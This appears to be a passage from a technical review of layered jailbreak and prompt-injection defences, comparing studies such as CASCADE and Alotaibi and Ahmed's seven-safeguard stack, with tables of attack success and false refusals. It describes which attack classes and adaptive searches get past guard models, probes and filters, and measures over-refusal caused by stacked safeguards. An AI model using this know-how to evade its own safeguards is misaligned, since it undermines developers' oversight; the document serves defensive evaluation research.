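The last row of the table also deserves more attention than it gets in the study's conclusion. Without the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the worst leak scored 0.10, less than a single secret. Each of the combined defences failed within 277 rounds when used alone, but together they kept all three secrets for 500 rounds, at least by this measure. No one could have predicted this from their separate results.

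The team also tested three models with their normal safety settings but no added defences. All three leaked every secret, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 within 10 rounds and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by round 300. Each model also served as the attacker in its own test, so Claude may have lasted longer partly because it was worse at attacking or more likely to refuse.

### What an exact match can protect

The result of zero leaks in 15,000 shows that the filter reliably blocks exact copies of the secrets, but not that the secrets were safe, because the filter and the scoring both look for exact matches. If the model reworded or encoded a secret, the filter would let it through and the scoring wouldn't count it as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that some attacks obtained information about a secret without the model ever writing it out. A fairer test would check whether the attacker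 could work out the secret from the answers.

Even a perfect exact-match filter only works when developers can list the forbidden output in advance. They can do this for passwords and access keys, though Deep and colleagues recommend keeping these out of the model's instructions. Nobody can list every way of explaining how to make a weapon, so an output filter for harmful advice has to judge meaning and will make the same kinds of error as the guard models.

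Before an agent sends a payment, a program can check the recipient against an approved list, however persuasive the injection was. But one of AgentDojo's user tasks is to pay a bill whose payment details are in a file. A rule that allowed payments only to recipients named by the user would block both the attacker's transfer and the legitimate one.

Tasks that leave more to the agent also seem easier to attack. *AutoDojo* sorted its banking tasks by how much the user had specified. With no defence, adaptive attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 66.7% of cases when the user left the action open and in 13.9% when the user specified the task fully. He et al. left out systems such as CaMeL, which plan an agent's actions before it reads untrusted data, because current benchmarks don't allow a fair comparison with other defences. In some tasks the advance plan makes the injection irrelevant,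 while in others the agent can't complete the task without letting untrusted data influence its actions.

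## The CASCADE study of combined defences

In their CASCADE study of September 2026, Luo and Han tried to find out which jailbreak defences a chatbot's developer should use at each stage of the pipeline, and which to combine across stages. They chose five representative attacks from 19 and screened out those of 15 defences that made the chatbot too much less useful. They then tested the remaining defences within each stage, and finally combined defences from different stages.

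They describe it as, to their knowledge, the first systematic study of such combinations. Long, Wang and colleagues (2025) had already compared combinations of defences in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, but they used models that also take images as input, and they left out external filters such as guard models.

### Choosing five attacks

Luo and Han ran the attacks on six models, from Vicuna-7B to Claude Sonnet 4, using the same 100 harmful requests they had sent in plain form. Each attack had a query budget, a limit on its tries per request.

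| Attack class | Attacks | Tries per request | Highest average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffixes and templates prepared on open models | 5 | 15 | 59.2% |
| Instructions about the style of the answer | 3 | 5 | 49.5% |
| Personas | 3 | 5 | 38.5% |
| Disguised requests | 4 | 36 | 92.5% |
| Prompts written by another language model | 4 | 80 | 76.2% |

Only attacks in the same class had the same budget, so the table doesn't rank the classes. The budget limits also reflect those real attackers face, since queries cost money and repeated suspicious ones may get an account noticed.

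Chouldechova and colleagues recommend comparing any new jailbreak with repeated plain requests. On Vicuna, 80 plain tries succeeded on 98% of requests, and none of the four attacks in the last row exceeded 91%.

The five representative attacks are the strongest from each class except personas, plus a second suffix attack. Persona attacks almost never worked on GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.

### Usefulness before protection

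The 15 defences fall into three groups: input filters, output filters and input modifications. Luo and Han call the filters "guards". Input modifications add safety text to the prompt or alter it. Luo and Han tested WildGuard, an open guard model, and OpenAI's moderation service as both input and output guards.

The CASCADE study measured usefulness by running harmless instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark through three models, with and without each defence, and having a language model judge the answers. The researchers kept the four best-scoring defences in each group. They considered setting a fixed limit on the loss of usefulness, such as 10%, but thought it would be hard to justify because AlpacaEval scores measure relative quality.

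Ranking defences within groups had odd results. The study eliminated OpenAI's moderation service as an output guard, where it lowered usefulness by 16.6%, but kept an input modification that lowered it by 16.3% and turned out to give almost no protection. Defences that failed the screen weren't tested against the attacks, so the study can't show whether any of them would have given enough protection to justify the loss of usefulness.

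### Results within each stage

Luo and Han tested the remaining defences on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, with the same query budgets as before. Their main measure is the relative reduction in attack success, averaged with equal weight over five attacks on each of the two models. For example, an attack that rewords the request inside a scenario succeeded on 91% of requests to Vicuna without a defence and on 39% with Llama Guard, a relative reduction of 57%.

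| Defence | Stage | Reduction in attack success | Change in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Input guard | 79.9% | −9.6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | Input guard | 70.1% | −6.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Input guard | 54.0% | −0.8% |
| Filter for improbable text | Input guard | 19.2% | −8.9% |
| Safety reminder | Input modification | 18.1% | −6.7% |
| Examples of refusals | Input modification | 12.1% | −1.5% |
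| Optimised suffix (RPO) | Input modification | 2.2% | −16.3% |
| Optimised suffix (DPP) | Input modification | 2.1% | −7.1% |
| WildGuard | Output guard | 70.8% | −6.8% |
| GuardReasoner | Output guard | 67.2% | −8.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Output guard | 67.0% | −4.1% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | Output guard | 15.8% | −7.4% |

The input modifications did badly, and their order mattered when Luo and Han combined them. Adding the reminder first and then the examples of refusals reduced attack success by 21.9% and usefulness by 9.7%. The reverse order reduced attack success by 30.5% and usefulness by 13.9%. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the separate results. Work by Long and colleagues may partly explain the loss of usefulness. They found that safety reminders make a model more likely to refuse both harmful and harmless requests, and that combining several such defences strengthens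 both effects.

The input guards combined much better. Adding Prompt Guard to WildGuard raised the reduction from 79.9% to 86.7% with no further loss of usefulness. All four input guards together reached 95.4%.

Prompt Guard also helped against an attack that it couldn't stop alone. With only Prompt Guard in place, the rewording attack succeeded on 94% of requests to Vicuna, no fewer than without it. But adding Prompt Guard to WildGuard lowered the attack's success rate from 60% to 43%. The large query budget probably explains this. If Prompt Guard blocks some of 80 prompts, a model with no other defence will answer one of the others. When WildGuard has already stopped most of the prompts that work, Prompt Guard is more likely to stop the rest.

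### Do the output guards miss the same attacks?

Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that Luo and Han did not estimate the extent to which their defences fail on different inputs. The published rates still allow a rough comparison with the prediction for unrelated misses (r = 0 in the two-component formula). Output guards suit this comparison because several of them can judge the same answer without changing it.

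Llama Guard alone reduces attack success by 67.0%, leaving 33.0% of it, and WildGuard alone leaves 29.2%. If the two guards' misses were independent, using both would leave 0.330 × 0.292 = 9.6%, a reduction of about 90.4%. The measured reduction was 83.7%, which left 16.3%. For all four output guards, the same calculation predicts a reduction of about 97.3%, but Luo and Han measured 87.6%, which left more than four times as much attack success as predicted.

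These products are only a rough guide, because each percentage averages results from very different attacks. The next table applies the calculation to each attack on Vicuna separately.

| Attack on Vicuna | No guard | Llama Guard | WildGuard | Both, predicted | Both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared template and suffix (Adaptive) | 100% | 6% | 24% | 1.4% | 4% |
| Prepared suffix (DSN) | 93% | 13% | 14% | 2.0% | 7% |
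| Instructions that discourage refusal | 94% | 4% | 9% | 0.4% | 2% |
| Request hidden in a sequence of prompts (SequentialBreak) | 100% | 97% | 65% | 63% | 56% |
| Rewording inside a scenario (ReNeLLM) | 91% | 39% | 38% | 16% | 11% |

If we predict the reduction separately for each of the ten pairs of attack and model and then average the results, we get 83.6% for the two guards and 87.4% for all four, both within 0.2 points of the measured values. The large gap in the first calculation therefore comes mostly from differences between attacks. Both guards do badly against SequentialBreak, and multiplying their overall averages hides this.

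The close match is partly luck, since the predictions for individual attacks are too low for three and too high for the other two. They can be too high because a request counts against a guard if any attempt at that request gets past it. One attempt may get past Llama Guard and another past WildGuard, but the request counts against the pair only if a single attempt gets past both.

Where the predictions are too low, the guards may really share weaknesses, or the grader may be wrong. A harmless answer that the grader marks as harmful would pass every good guard, so it would look like a shared miss. Luo and Han checked their grader against human labels and found it was right on 90% of sampled answers from defended systems. They deliberately included experiments with doubtful labels in the full check, so the error rate in the whole study may be lower. But when only a few attacks succeed against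 a stack, even a few grading errors matter.

Checking prompts worked better against SequentialBreak than adding output guards. The attack still succeeded on 53% of requests to Vicuna with all four output guards in place, but on only 9% when Prompt Guard and WildGuard checked the prompts.

The guards' false alarms also overlapped, so using both guards reduced usefulness by less than the sum of their separate effects. Llama Guard alone reduced it by 4.1% and WildGuard alone by 6.8%, but together they reduced it by only 7.4%. On GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, adding Llama Guard to WildGuard caused no measurable further reduction.

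### Three recommended combinations

In the last step, Luo and Han again ranked combinations by usefulness. They took the best four that covered two stages and the best four that covered three, and tested these eight against the attacks. They then recommended one combination for each of three aims. The one they recommended for efficiency uses only input guards.

| Aim | Components, in order | Average reduction | Change in usefulness | Parameters | Added delay |
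|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Prompt Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard; safety reminder; Llama Guard, WildGuard and GuardReasoner | 97.4% | −9.2% | 43.1 billion | 2.16 s |
| Usefulness | Prompt Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard; Llama Guard and WildGuard | 94.6% | −7.8% | 35.1 billion | 0.48 s |
| Efficiency | Prompt Guard and WildGuard | 86.7% | −9.6% | 7.1 billion | −0.02 s |

The number of parameters is a rough measure of the memory the defences need. The delay is the average change in response time for Llama 3.1 8B on harmless instructions. It can be negative, presumably because the model doesn't spend time answering a blocked prompt.

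The average reductions make the three combinations look more similar than they are. The best of the five attacks succeeded on 7% of requests against the security combination, 20% against the usefulness combination and 57% against the efficiency combination, in each case on the more vulnerable of the two models. A company worried about a determined attacker would have good reason to pay for one of the stronger combinations.

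The efficiency combination also reduces usefulness slightly more than the security combination does, so its only advantages are memory and speed. Most of the security combination's delay comes from GuardReasoner. Without it, the combination reduced attack success by 96.7% and added no delay. For many products, that would be a better choice than waiting two seconds for another 0.7 percentage points.

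The measured loss of usefulness, however, was 10.2% without GuardReasoner and 9.2% with it. Removing a guard can't cause more answers to be blocked, so the one-point difference is probably noise. Luo and Han used the usefulness ranking to choose which combinations to test, and some of those choices may have depended on differences this small.

The 94.6% average reduction is also calculated from inconsistent figures. Prompt Guard alone blocked every prompt from the Adaptive attack, but the study reports that 3% of requests succeeded once two output guards were added behind Prompt Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard. An output guard can't release a prompt that an input guard has already blocked. The results for the attack that discourages refusal have the same problem. Setting these impossible successes to zero would raise the average reduction to about 95.5%, so the error hardly affects the recommendation.

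### Two newer models

Luo and Han chose the combinations using Vicuna and GPT-3.5, so they also tested the combinations on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They used 200 requests from HarmBench, of which only 13.5% overlapped with the original 100. They also measured false refusals on the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest. Neither model refused any of these without the defences.

| Combination and model | Average reduction | Success of best attack | Change in usefulness | False refusals |
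|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security, GPT-5.4-mini | 100.0% | 0% | +1.4% | 7.6% |
| Security, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 96.3% | 16.5% | −0.5% | 8.0% |
| Usefulness, GPT-5.4-mini | 92.3% | 1.0% | −1.9% | 8.0% |
| Usefulness, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 96.1% | 13.0% | −2.5% | 7.2% |
| Efficiency, GPT-5.4-mini | 90.4% | 21.5% | −6.3% | 1.2% |
| Efficiency, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.8% | 57.0% | −10.1% | 1.2% |

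The reductions are similar to the original ones, which is good evidence that the combinations are useful beyond the two older models. But the results for GPT-5.4-mini also show that combinations with similar averages can differ greatly against the best attack. The usefulness combination averages 92.3% and the efficiency combination 90.4%, yet the best attack succeeds 1% of the time against the first and 21.5% against the second.

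This happens because the average gives every attack equal weight, even if it rarely worked without a defence. The DSN suffix succeeded on 2% of requests to GPT-5.4-mini, or four of 200, when there was no defence. The usefulness combination cut this to one, a reduction of only 75%. That result counts as much in the average as the 100% reduction for the Adaptive attack, which fell from 74% to zero.

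The two measures of usefulness also rank the combinations differently. The efficiency combination had by far the fewest false refusals on XSTest but the largest loss on AlpacaEval. Luo and Han attribute most of the security combination's false refusals to extreme borderline prompts, such as questions about a fictional character's credit card details. They think its AlpacaEval score rose on GPT-5.4-mini because the safety reminder led to clearer answers. The XSTest result matters more for a developer whose users often ask borderline questions, as security researchers do.

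### What the design leaves out

Luo and Han selected their attacks using models without added defences, and acknowledge that this may miss attacks aimed at particular defences. They thought readers could accuse them of cherry-picking if they chose the attacks that worked best against certain guards, and that testing every attack against every defence would take too much compute. The experiments already used about 2,200 GPU-hours.

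Still, the choice of attacks probably favours the guards. One attack that translates requests into other languages succeeded on 100% of requests to Vicuna and 95% to GPT-3.5, the two models used to test the defences. The study excluded it because it failed completely on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. A guard that is weaker in some languages might have done badly against it. The five chosen attacks also weren't redesigned to get past the guards, so the 97.4% isn't an estimate of protection against an attacker who adapts to them.

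Luo and Han also made every attack single-turn, limiting it to one user message in a new conversation. They did this to compare the attacks fairly, because published attacks make different assumptions about what the attacker controls, and some need to change the developer's instructions. Luo and Han accept that attacks spread over several messages are a substantial risk that their results don't cover.

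The study also leaves out the strongest proprietary models, because in pilot runs their own safeguards kept attack success near zero, which left almost nothing for an added defence to reduce. Full tests would have been expensive too, and results could have changed between runs because providers may apply stricter filters to accounts that repeatedly break their rules. Luo and Han suggest that future researchers use companies' red-teaming programmes, if these allow testers to control the internal safeguards.

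These reasons are sensible, but they make the results more useful to some developers than to others. A developer building on an open-weight model or a small commercial one can learn a good deal from CASCADE. For a frontier model that already refuses nearly all of these attacks, cutting their success rate by 97% might prevent very few harmful answers, and the false refusals would remain.

Choosing the best defences one stage at a time also limits the search. Luo and Han tested 33 options within single stages, each a defence or a combination of defences. These options could be joined across stages in 1,604 ways, and they measured attack success for eight of them. They note that the method would find the best pipeline only if the stages were independent, and that two mediocre choices may work well together.

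Interactions between defences can be severe in other systems. In *DefenseComposer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 65 stacks of one to four prompt-injection defences on AgentDojo. One stack of four stopped every fixed attack, but the agent completed only 5% of its harmless tasks, compared with 80% without defences. It completed 57.5% with only the first two defences and 50% with only the last two. If the effects of the two pairs were independent, it would have completed about 36% with all four.

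Chen and colleagues examined the 38 failed tasks and attributed 30 to interactions between defences. In some, one defence reworded or removed text that a later one needed to approve the agent's action. Repairing these handoffs raised completion to 35%. A chatbot has fewer handoffs than an agent. Luo and Han also checked the usefulness of their full combinations, so they would have noticed a failure this large. They could more easily have missed a good combination whose parts looked poor separately.

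A joint search over all the stages might find one. Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, tried this on a small scale, combining four optional safety instructions with three filter settings for a 7-billion-parameter model. Abdulkadir first tested all 48 configurations as a baseline. An optimisation program then found similarly good ones in about an eighth of the time by trying 24 configurations on a few prompts each and retesting the best five in full.

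The search method is promising, but the safety scores are doubtful because Abdulkadir used the same classifier as filter and grader. Even when the filter replaced every answer that the classifier scored as more likely harmful than not, the classifier still counted about 90% of jailbreaks as successful. Its input includes the prompt as well as the answer, so it may have been flagging the jailbreak prompts even when the answer was a refusal. A joint search optimises whatever the grader measures, so a larger version would need a separate and more accurate grader.

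## Seven safeguards measured singly and as one stack

Luo and Han tested combinations of defences against attacks that weren't aimed at those defences. In August 2026, Alotaibi and Ahmed published a study that used an adaptive attack. They attacked seven safeguards one at a time and then the assembled stack, so their results show how well tests of the parts predict the performance of the whole. An earlier version of the work, *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble* (Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues, 2026), made the same comparison and got the opposite result.

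### The stack and the attack

The stack protects Vicuna-7B in one set of experiments and Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses far more readily, in a second. Two filters first compute statistics on the prompt's text. The likelihood filter detects improbable passages, and the token-anomaly filter detects unusual tokens. Next, one probe reads an early layer of the model and another reads a middle layer. A Llama Guard model with 8 billion parameters then checks both the prompt and the answer.

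The last two safeguards change what the model writes. A priming prompt adds text that inclines the model to refuse. An aggregator makes several slightly altered copies of the prompt, has the model respond to each, and returns a refusal or an answer, whichever is in the majority. An attack succeeds only if it gets past all seven safeguards.

The main attack is an automated search that writes fluent prompts and keeps recombining the more promising ones. When there is a safeguard, the search favours prompts that the safeguard lets through. It starts from the prompts it found for the undefended model, so an attack on a safeguard always gets more search than an attack on the undefended model. The team ran the search three times for each of 100 harmful requests, from different random starting points, for a total of 300 attempts per safeguard.

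The table shows the results on Vicuna, with two fixed attacks for comparison. The first three numeric columns are attack success rates, and the last is the false refusal rate on 100 harmless prompts matched by topic to the harmful ones.

| Safeguard | Plain requests | Fixed suffix | Adaptive search | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 32% | 74% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | 7% | 0% | 72% | 8% |
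| Token-anomaly filter | 7% | 32% | 74% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | 3% | 32% | 75% | 15% |
| Middle-layer probe | 3% | 29% | 73% | 26% |
| Priming prompt | 3% | 13% | 75% | 39% |
| Aggregator | 3% | 5% | 65% | 20% |
| Guard model | 0% | 0% | 3% | 26% |

Only the guard model made a large difference against the adaptive search. The aggregator helped a little, and the other five safeguards had no measurable effect. The likelihood filter blocked every prompt that carried the fixed suffix but none of the fluent ones. A developer who tested only with that suffix would have thought the filter perfect and the aggregator nearly perfect.

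### Three quantities

Whether two safeguards "fail together" can mean three different things, and Alotaibi and Ahmed measure each separately.

The team measures three things. The first is whether two safeguards are vulnerable on the same requests. To test this, the team attacks each safeguard on its own, notes which of the 100 requests got a harmful answer, and compares the two lists. The second is whether both safeguards miss the same prompt, which requires them to judge identical text. The third is how often an attacker gets a harmful answer from the assembled stack.

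None of these measures determines another. Suppose that, for one request, the search gets past a filter with a story and past a probe with a formal letter. By the first measure, both safeguards are vulnerable on that request. But if the filter blocks the letter and the probe blocks the story, neither prompt gets past both. An attacker who faces the two safeguards together might or might not find a third prompt that does. That outcome can't be predicted from the lists of separate successes, even combined with both safeguards' verdicts on the first two prompts.

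### The attack without any safeguard

Among the six safeguards other than the guard model, the correlations between lists of vulnerable requests range from 0.49 to 0.65 across the 15 pairs, so the safeguards seem at first to share many weaknesses. In the formula for two components, correlations this high would make a second safeguard much less useful than its own miss rate suggests.

Alotaibi and Ahmed's most useful addition is a control, in which they compared the three runs of the search against Vicuna with no safeguard. The lists of successful requests correlated at 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, an average of 0.620. This attack on these requests therefore produces a correlation of about 0.6 even without a safeguard.

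Five of the 15 pairs had a correlation above 0.620, but the largest excess was 0.026, while the three control values differ among themselves by up to 0.094. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that any pair fails together more than the attack repeats itself. The safeguards' similar designs may not be why they fail together. Even the two probes, which the team trained on the same data and which read the same network, exceeded 0.620 by only 0.026. The results don't show that the safeguards fail independently, since independent failures would have a correlation near zero.

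The control needs several runs. After two runs, no pair was above its average. The third run lowered that average by 0.038, which put five pairs at least nominally above it.

Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues had no such control in the earlier version. They found positive correlations in all 15 pairs and concluded that the safeguards' failures were not independent. That conclusion still holds, but the control removes most of the reason to attribute the dependence to the safeguards. The revised study also reports a flaw in an earlier version's searches, which shared a sequence of random numbers. The searches for two safeguards that blocked nothing could therefore be identical, and the two lists would match for that reason alone.

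### Easy and hard requests

Much of the correlation probably comes from differences between the requests. Suppose half of them are easy, so that an attack gets past any safeguard 90% of the time, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. On each request, let two safeguards fail independently. Each fails on half the requests overall, and both fail on

0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 41%.

If difficulty did not vary, both safeguards would fail together on only 25%. The correlation between their failures is (0.41 − 0.25)/0.25 = 0.64, even though the two safeguards share no weakness.

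Alotaibi and Ahmed estimate the size of this effect with a statistical model in which the log-odds of a successful attack are the sum of one number for the safeguard and one for the request. The request numbers have a standard deviation of 2.73. The remaining randomness in such a model has a variance of π²/3, so differences between requests account for 2.73²/(2.73² + π²/3), or 69%, of the variation within any one safeguard.

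The team then estimated how much of the correlation between safeguards difficulty explains. The model predicts an average correlation of 0.487 if difficulty is all that the 15 pairs share, which is 83% of the measured 0.585. A more direct method adjusts for how often each request succeeded without a safeguard, which lowers the average from 0.585 to 0.171, a reduction of 71%. The two methods define "explained" differently, so their results can differ without contradiction. On Llama 2 the second method gives only 34%, which suggests that difficulty matters most when the attack succeeds on most requests.

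An engineer who measures high correlations might replace one of two similar safeguards with a different design. If the correlation comes from easy requests, the replacement will fail on those too, and training the model to refuse them more reliably might help more.

### Blocks that prevent nothing

To measure the second quantity, the team collected the final prompts from all eight searches, one for each safeguard and one for undefended Vicuna. It then gave all 800 prompts to every safeguard and to undefended Vicuna.

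Neither the likelihood filter nor the early-layer probe blocked any of the 800 prompts, so Vicuna's own answer came back every time. Their failures were therefore identical, with a correlation of exactly 1, and each also had a correlation of 1 with the undefended model. An evaluator who hadn't included the undefended model could easily have mistaken these inactive safeguards for ones with a shared blind spot. The token-anomaly filter blocked seven of the prompts, the middle-layer probe 30 and the guard model 786.

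The comparison also shows whether the attacks were specific to one safeguard. With the guard model excluded, prompts succeeded 71.7% of the time against the safeguard they were written for and 69.5% of the time against the others. Most of the safeguards hadn't changed what the attacker was facing, so these similar rates are weak evidence that attacks transfer between defences, though evaluators often read such figures that way.

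The safeguards were more active on Llama 2, but their block rates were a poor measure of how many harmful answers they prevented. The middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts (64%), and nearly all of those would have failed anyway. Almost the same prompts got harmful answers with the probe as without it (correlation 0.965). The token-anomaly filter blocked only 295 prompts, but many of those would have worked, so its correlation with the undefended model was lower, at 0.520.

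Both results come from a single run of the searches, so random variation was not measured. The team also used small probes it had trained itself, so the results provide little evidence about better probes, such as the one Anthropic pairs with a classifier in production.

### Rules and language-model judges

Safeguards that work in different ways can fail on different inputs, provided each catches some of what it should. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this for checks on the actions an AI agent proposes, such as a command to delete files. The checks were a set of 174 text-matching rules and four general-purpose language models acting as judges. Yang ran all five on the same 560 actions that should be blocked.

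Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of these actions. Both judges missed 5.2% of the actions, compared with the roughly 1.1% expected if their misses were unrelated. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but the rules and one of those judges together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from unrelated misses.

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g),

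where g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. For the two judges, n = ln(0.052)/ln(0.105), or about 1.3. For the rules and the judge it is about 2.1. Judges from different companies did little better together than judges from the same one.

The measure shows how much the checks' mistakes overlap, not how many dangerous actions they stop. The rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a collection of cloud and infrastructure actions that they weren't written for. When one check misses about half the dangerous actions, only the other can catch them, even if the two checks' mistakes are unrelated.

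Improving one check may also add nothing to the stack. An extra pack of cloud rules lowered the rules' miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting an action passed to a human reviewer as a miss. But any three of the four judges already caught every additional action the pack caught.

Like Alotaibi and Ahmed, Yang tried to separate difficulty from shared weaknesses. Difficulty explained 32% to 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on how he measured difficulty and defined a miss, so he doesn't treat the remainder as proof of a shared weakness. The actions were also fixed in advance, whereas an attacker who knew the rules could write a command that matched none of them, leaving only the judge to catch it. The rules and the judge were nearly independent, which is a good reason to try combining them but doesn't guarantee protection against an adaptive attacker.

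### Predicted and measured attack success

A composition estimate predicts the whole stack's performance from tests of its parts. Alotaibi and Ahmed used as their estimate the share of requests on which every part failed when attacked separately. This accounts for correlation between the parts' failures, so it should be more accurate than multiplying the failure rates. They then ran the adaptive search against six assembled stacks.

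| Stack on Vicuna | Predicted | Measured | Best single part |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Likelihood and token-anomaly filters | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and priming prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Token-anomaly filter and aggregator | 59% | 66% | 65% |

The full stack is a weak test of the method, because the guard model stops nearly everything and any reasonable prediction would be close to zero. In the other five rows, 7 to 10 percentage points more attacks got through than predicted, and differences of this size are unlikely to be chance. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger part alone. The six-part stack did better than its strongest part by about 7 points, compared with a predicted 17.

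Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards. Their own control suggests a simpler explanation for the pairs. The search against undefended Vicuna succeeds on 74% of requests, and two runs correlate at 0.62. By the formula for two components, the share of requests on which both runs succeed is

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 67%.

If the two runs had attacked two safeguards that do nothing, the composition estimate would be 67%, while a single search would still succeed 74% of the time. The estimate would be 7 points too low even though no safeguards were interacting. The gaps for the four real pairs are between 6.7 and 8.7 points.

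The estimate is too low because it counts a request only if every separate search succeeds on it, and any of those searches can fail by chance. An attacker of the assembled stack runs only one search. With six safeguards, any of six searches can fail this way, so the same effect could also account for much of the 10-point gap in the six-part stack. Six runs against the undefended model would show how much of the gap it explains.

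The earlier version instead overestimated how many attacks would succeed. Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues predicted that 19% of requests would get through a stack of six safeguards that lacked the guard model. When they attacked that stack, the search found no prompt that passed all six, so the measured rate was 0%. Their token-anomaly filter was much stricter at the time, and attacks on it alone succeeded 35% of the time. The stricter filter presumably left few prompts that could pass all six safeguards.

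Bad luck in separate searches makes the composition estimate too low, and ignoring the difficulty of finding one prompt that passes every safeguard makes it too high. The first error is larger when the safeguards are nearly inactive, and the second can be larger when they are strict. A developer can't tell in advance which error will be larger, so the estimate isn't a safe upper or lower limit.

The 0% from the earlier version is no guarantee either, since a better search might have found a prompt that worked. Other researchers attacked a complete pipeline of safeguards and found that it stopped ordinary attacks but not one designed for the whole pipeline.

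### Refusals that no part causes alone

Predictions of false refusals were even less accurate. The team ran the seven-part stack on the 100 matched harmless prompts and on 400 prompts from OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests meant to reveal excessive refusal.

| Harmless prompts refused | Matched prompts | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna alone | 8% | 16% |
| Predicted: refused by at least one part | 60% | 90% |
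| Predicted if refusals were unrelated | 81% | 97% |
| Measured on the assembled stack | 83% | 99.5% |

Of the 100 harmless prompts, 60 were refused by at least one safeguard tested alone. That is fewer than the 81 expected if the safeguards' refusals were unrelated, because they refuse many of the same prompts. Despite this overlap, the assembled stack refused 83 prompts, including all 60 of those and 23 that no safeguard had refused alone.

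The stack can refuse a prompt that each safeguard would accept alone, because the priming prompt and the aggregator change the text that the model works on. If all seven safeguards only judged the original prompt, a prompt that each of them accepted would pass. Suppose the aggregator makes ten altered copies of a harmless question and the model refuses three, so the user gets an answer by majority. With the priming prompt alone, the model also answers the original question. But the altered copies are a little garbled, and with the priming prompt in place the model might refuse six of them, so the user gets a refusal. The probes also read different activations once the priming prompt and the aggregator have changed the input.

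These numbers are invented, and the study doesn't trace each of the 23 refusals to its cause. But the explanation fits the result for the stack without the guard model, which refused 82%, compared with a predicted 56%. It also fits what Long and colleagues found about safety reminders.

The refusal rates would be much lower for ordinary questions, since both sets of prompts are meant to be borderline, but the set-ups can still be compared. The guard model alone let 3% of attacks through and refused 26% of the matched prompts. With the other six safeguards added, 2% of attacks got through, a difference too small to measure reliably, and refusals of the matched prompts rose to 83%. A developer who already has the guard would be much worse off adding the others, at least against this attack.

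Chen and colleagues found something similar with agents. Their four-part stack stopped every fixed injection but left the agent able to complete only 5% of its harmless tasks. A different stack of two defences let through 0.4% of the injections and left the agent able to complete 77.5% of the tasks. When the team wrote attacks for each complete stack, both let through 8%, so the four-part stack lost its slight advantage in security.

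### A second attack and a threshold that did not transfer

The guard model's 3% result depends on the attack used. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the single-safeguard tests with a second attack, in which another language model reads the reply and rewrites its own prompt. This attack tried about 24 prompts per request, compared with about 720 for the first. The last column below counts a request as breached if either attack succeeded. Its figures are calculated from the study's counts of overlapping successes.

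| Safeguard on Vicuna | First attack | Second attack | Either attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 76% |
| Priming prompt | 75% | 7% | 76% |
| Aggregator | 65% | 19% | 69% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 21% |

The second attack did worse than the first against everything except the guard model, where it did better, with a success rate of 19%. Its search was by far the smaller of the two, so search size can't explain this exception. Alotaibi and Ahmed's explanation is that the first attack reuses a set of framing sentences, which the guard flags as a jailbreak, while the second rewrites the request itself until the guard classifies it as harmless.

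The guard stops 81% of the second attack's attempts, but this is weak evidence of its value because 78% of them fail with no safeguard at all. The "either attack" column is stronger evidence. An attacker who could use both methods would succeed on 76% of requests without the guard and 21% with it, so it remains by far the most useful of the seven safeguards. The priming prompt, by contrast, was useless against the first attack and the best safeguard against the second, but it gave no protection against an attacker who tried both.

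All the published results for the assembled stacks come from the first attack. Since the guard model provides nearly all of the seven-part stack's protection, the 2% figure may be much too low for an attacker who rewrites requests.

Thresholds also produced misleading results. The team set the middle-layer probe to block about 1% of 805 ordinary instructions, but at that setting it blocked 26% of the benchmark's harmless prompts, which are much closer in subject to the harmful ones. The probe separated the benchmark's harmful and harmless prompts fairly well, with an AUC of 0.93, but the threshold was wrong for them. A company that tuned a probe on everyday traffic could therefore badly underestimate how often the probe would block harmless requests from a chemist or a security researcher.

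The early-layer probe was better at telling two harmless collections apart (AUC 0.87) than at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones (0.64). It seems to have learned topics more than harm, much as Fomin's probes could recognise the dataset a prompt came from.

A threshold can also make a safeguard look stronger. In the earlier version, Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues first tuned the token-anomaly filter on the same 100 harmless prompts they used to measure its false refusals, and attack success was 35%. When they tuned it on the ordinary instructions instead, attack success rose to 64%, so most of the filter's apparent strength had come from the choice of tuning data.

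### How far the grader can be trusted

A language model graded the answers but refused to grade 240 of about 8,000, mostly ones from successful attacks. Counting those 240 as harmless would have lowered the attack success rates by 7 to 9 points for most safeguards. The team instead used the verdicts of another company's grader, which judged 167 of them to be harmful.

The first grader was also inconsistent, changing its verdict 4.7% of the time when it judged the same answer twice. To reduce this noise, the team had it judge every distinct answer five times and used the majority verdict. One of the researchers then labeled 618 answers, mostly difficult cases, without seeing the grader's verdicts. The grader had caught 69% of the answers the researcher labeled harmful, and the researcher agreed with 85% of the grader's harmful verdicts. Using the researcher's labels would have raised measured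 attack success by up to 6 points, depending on the safeguard.

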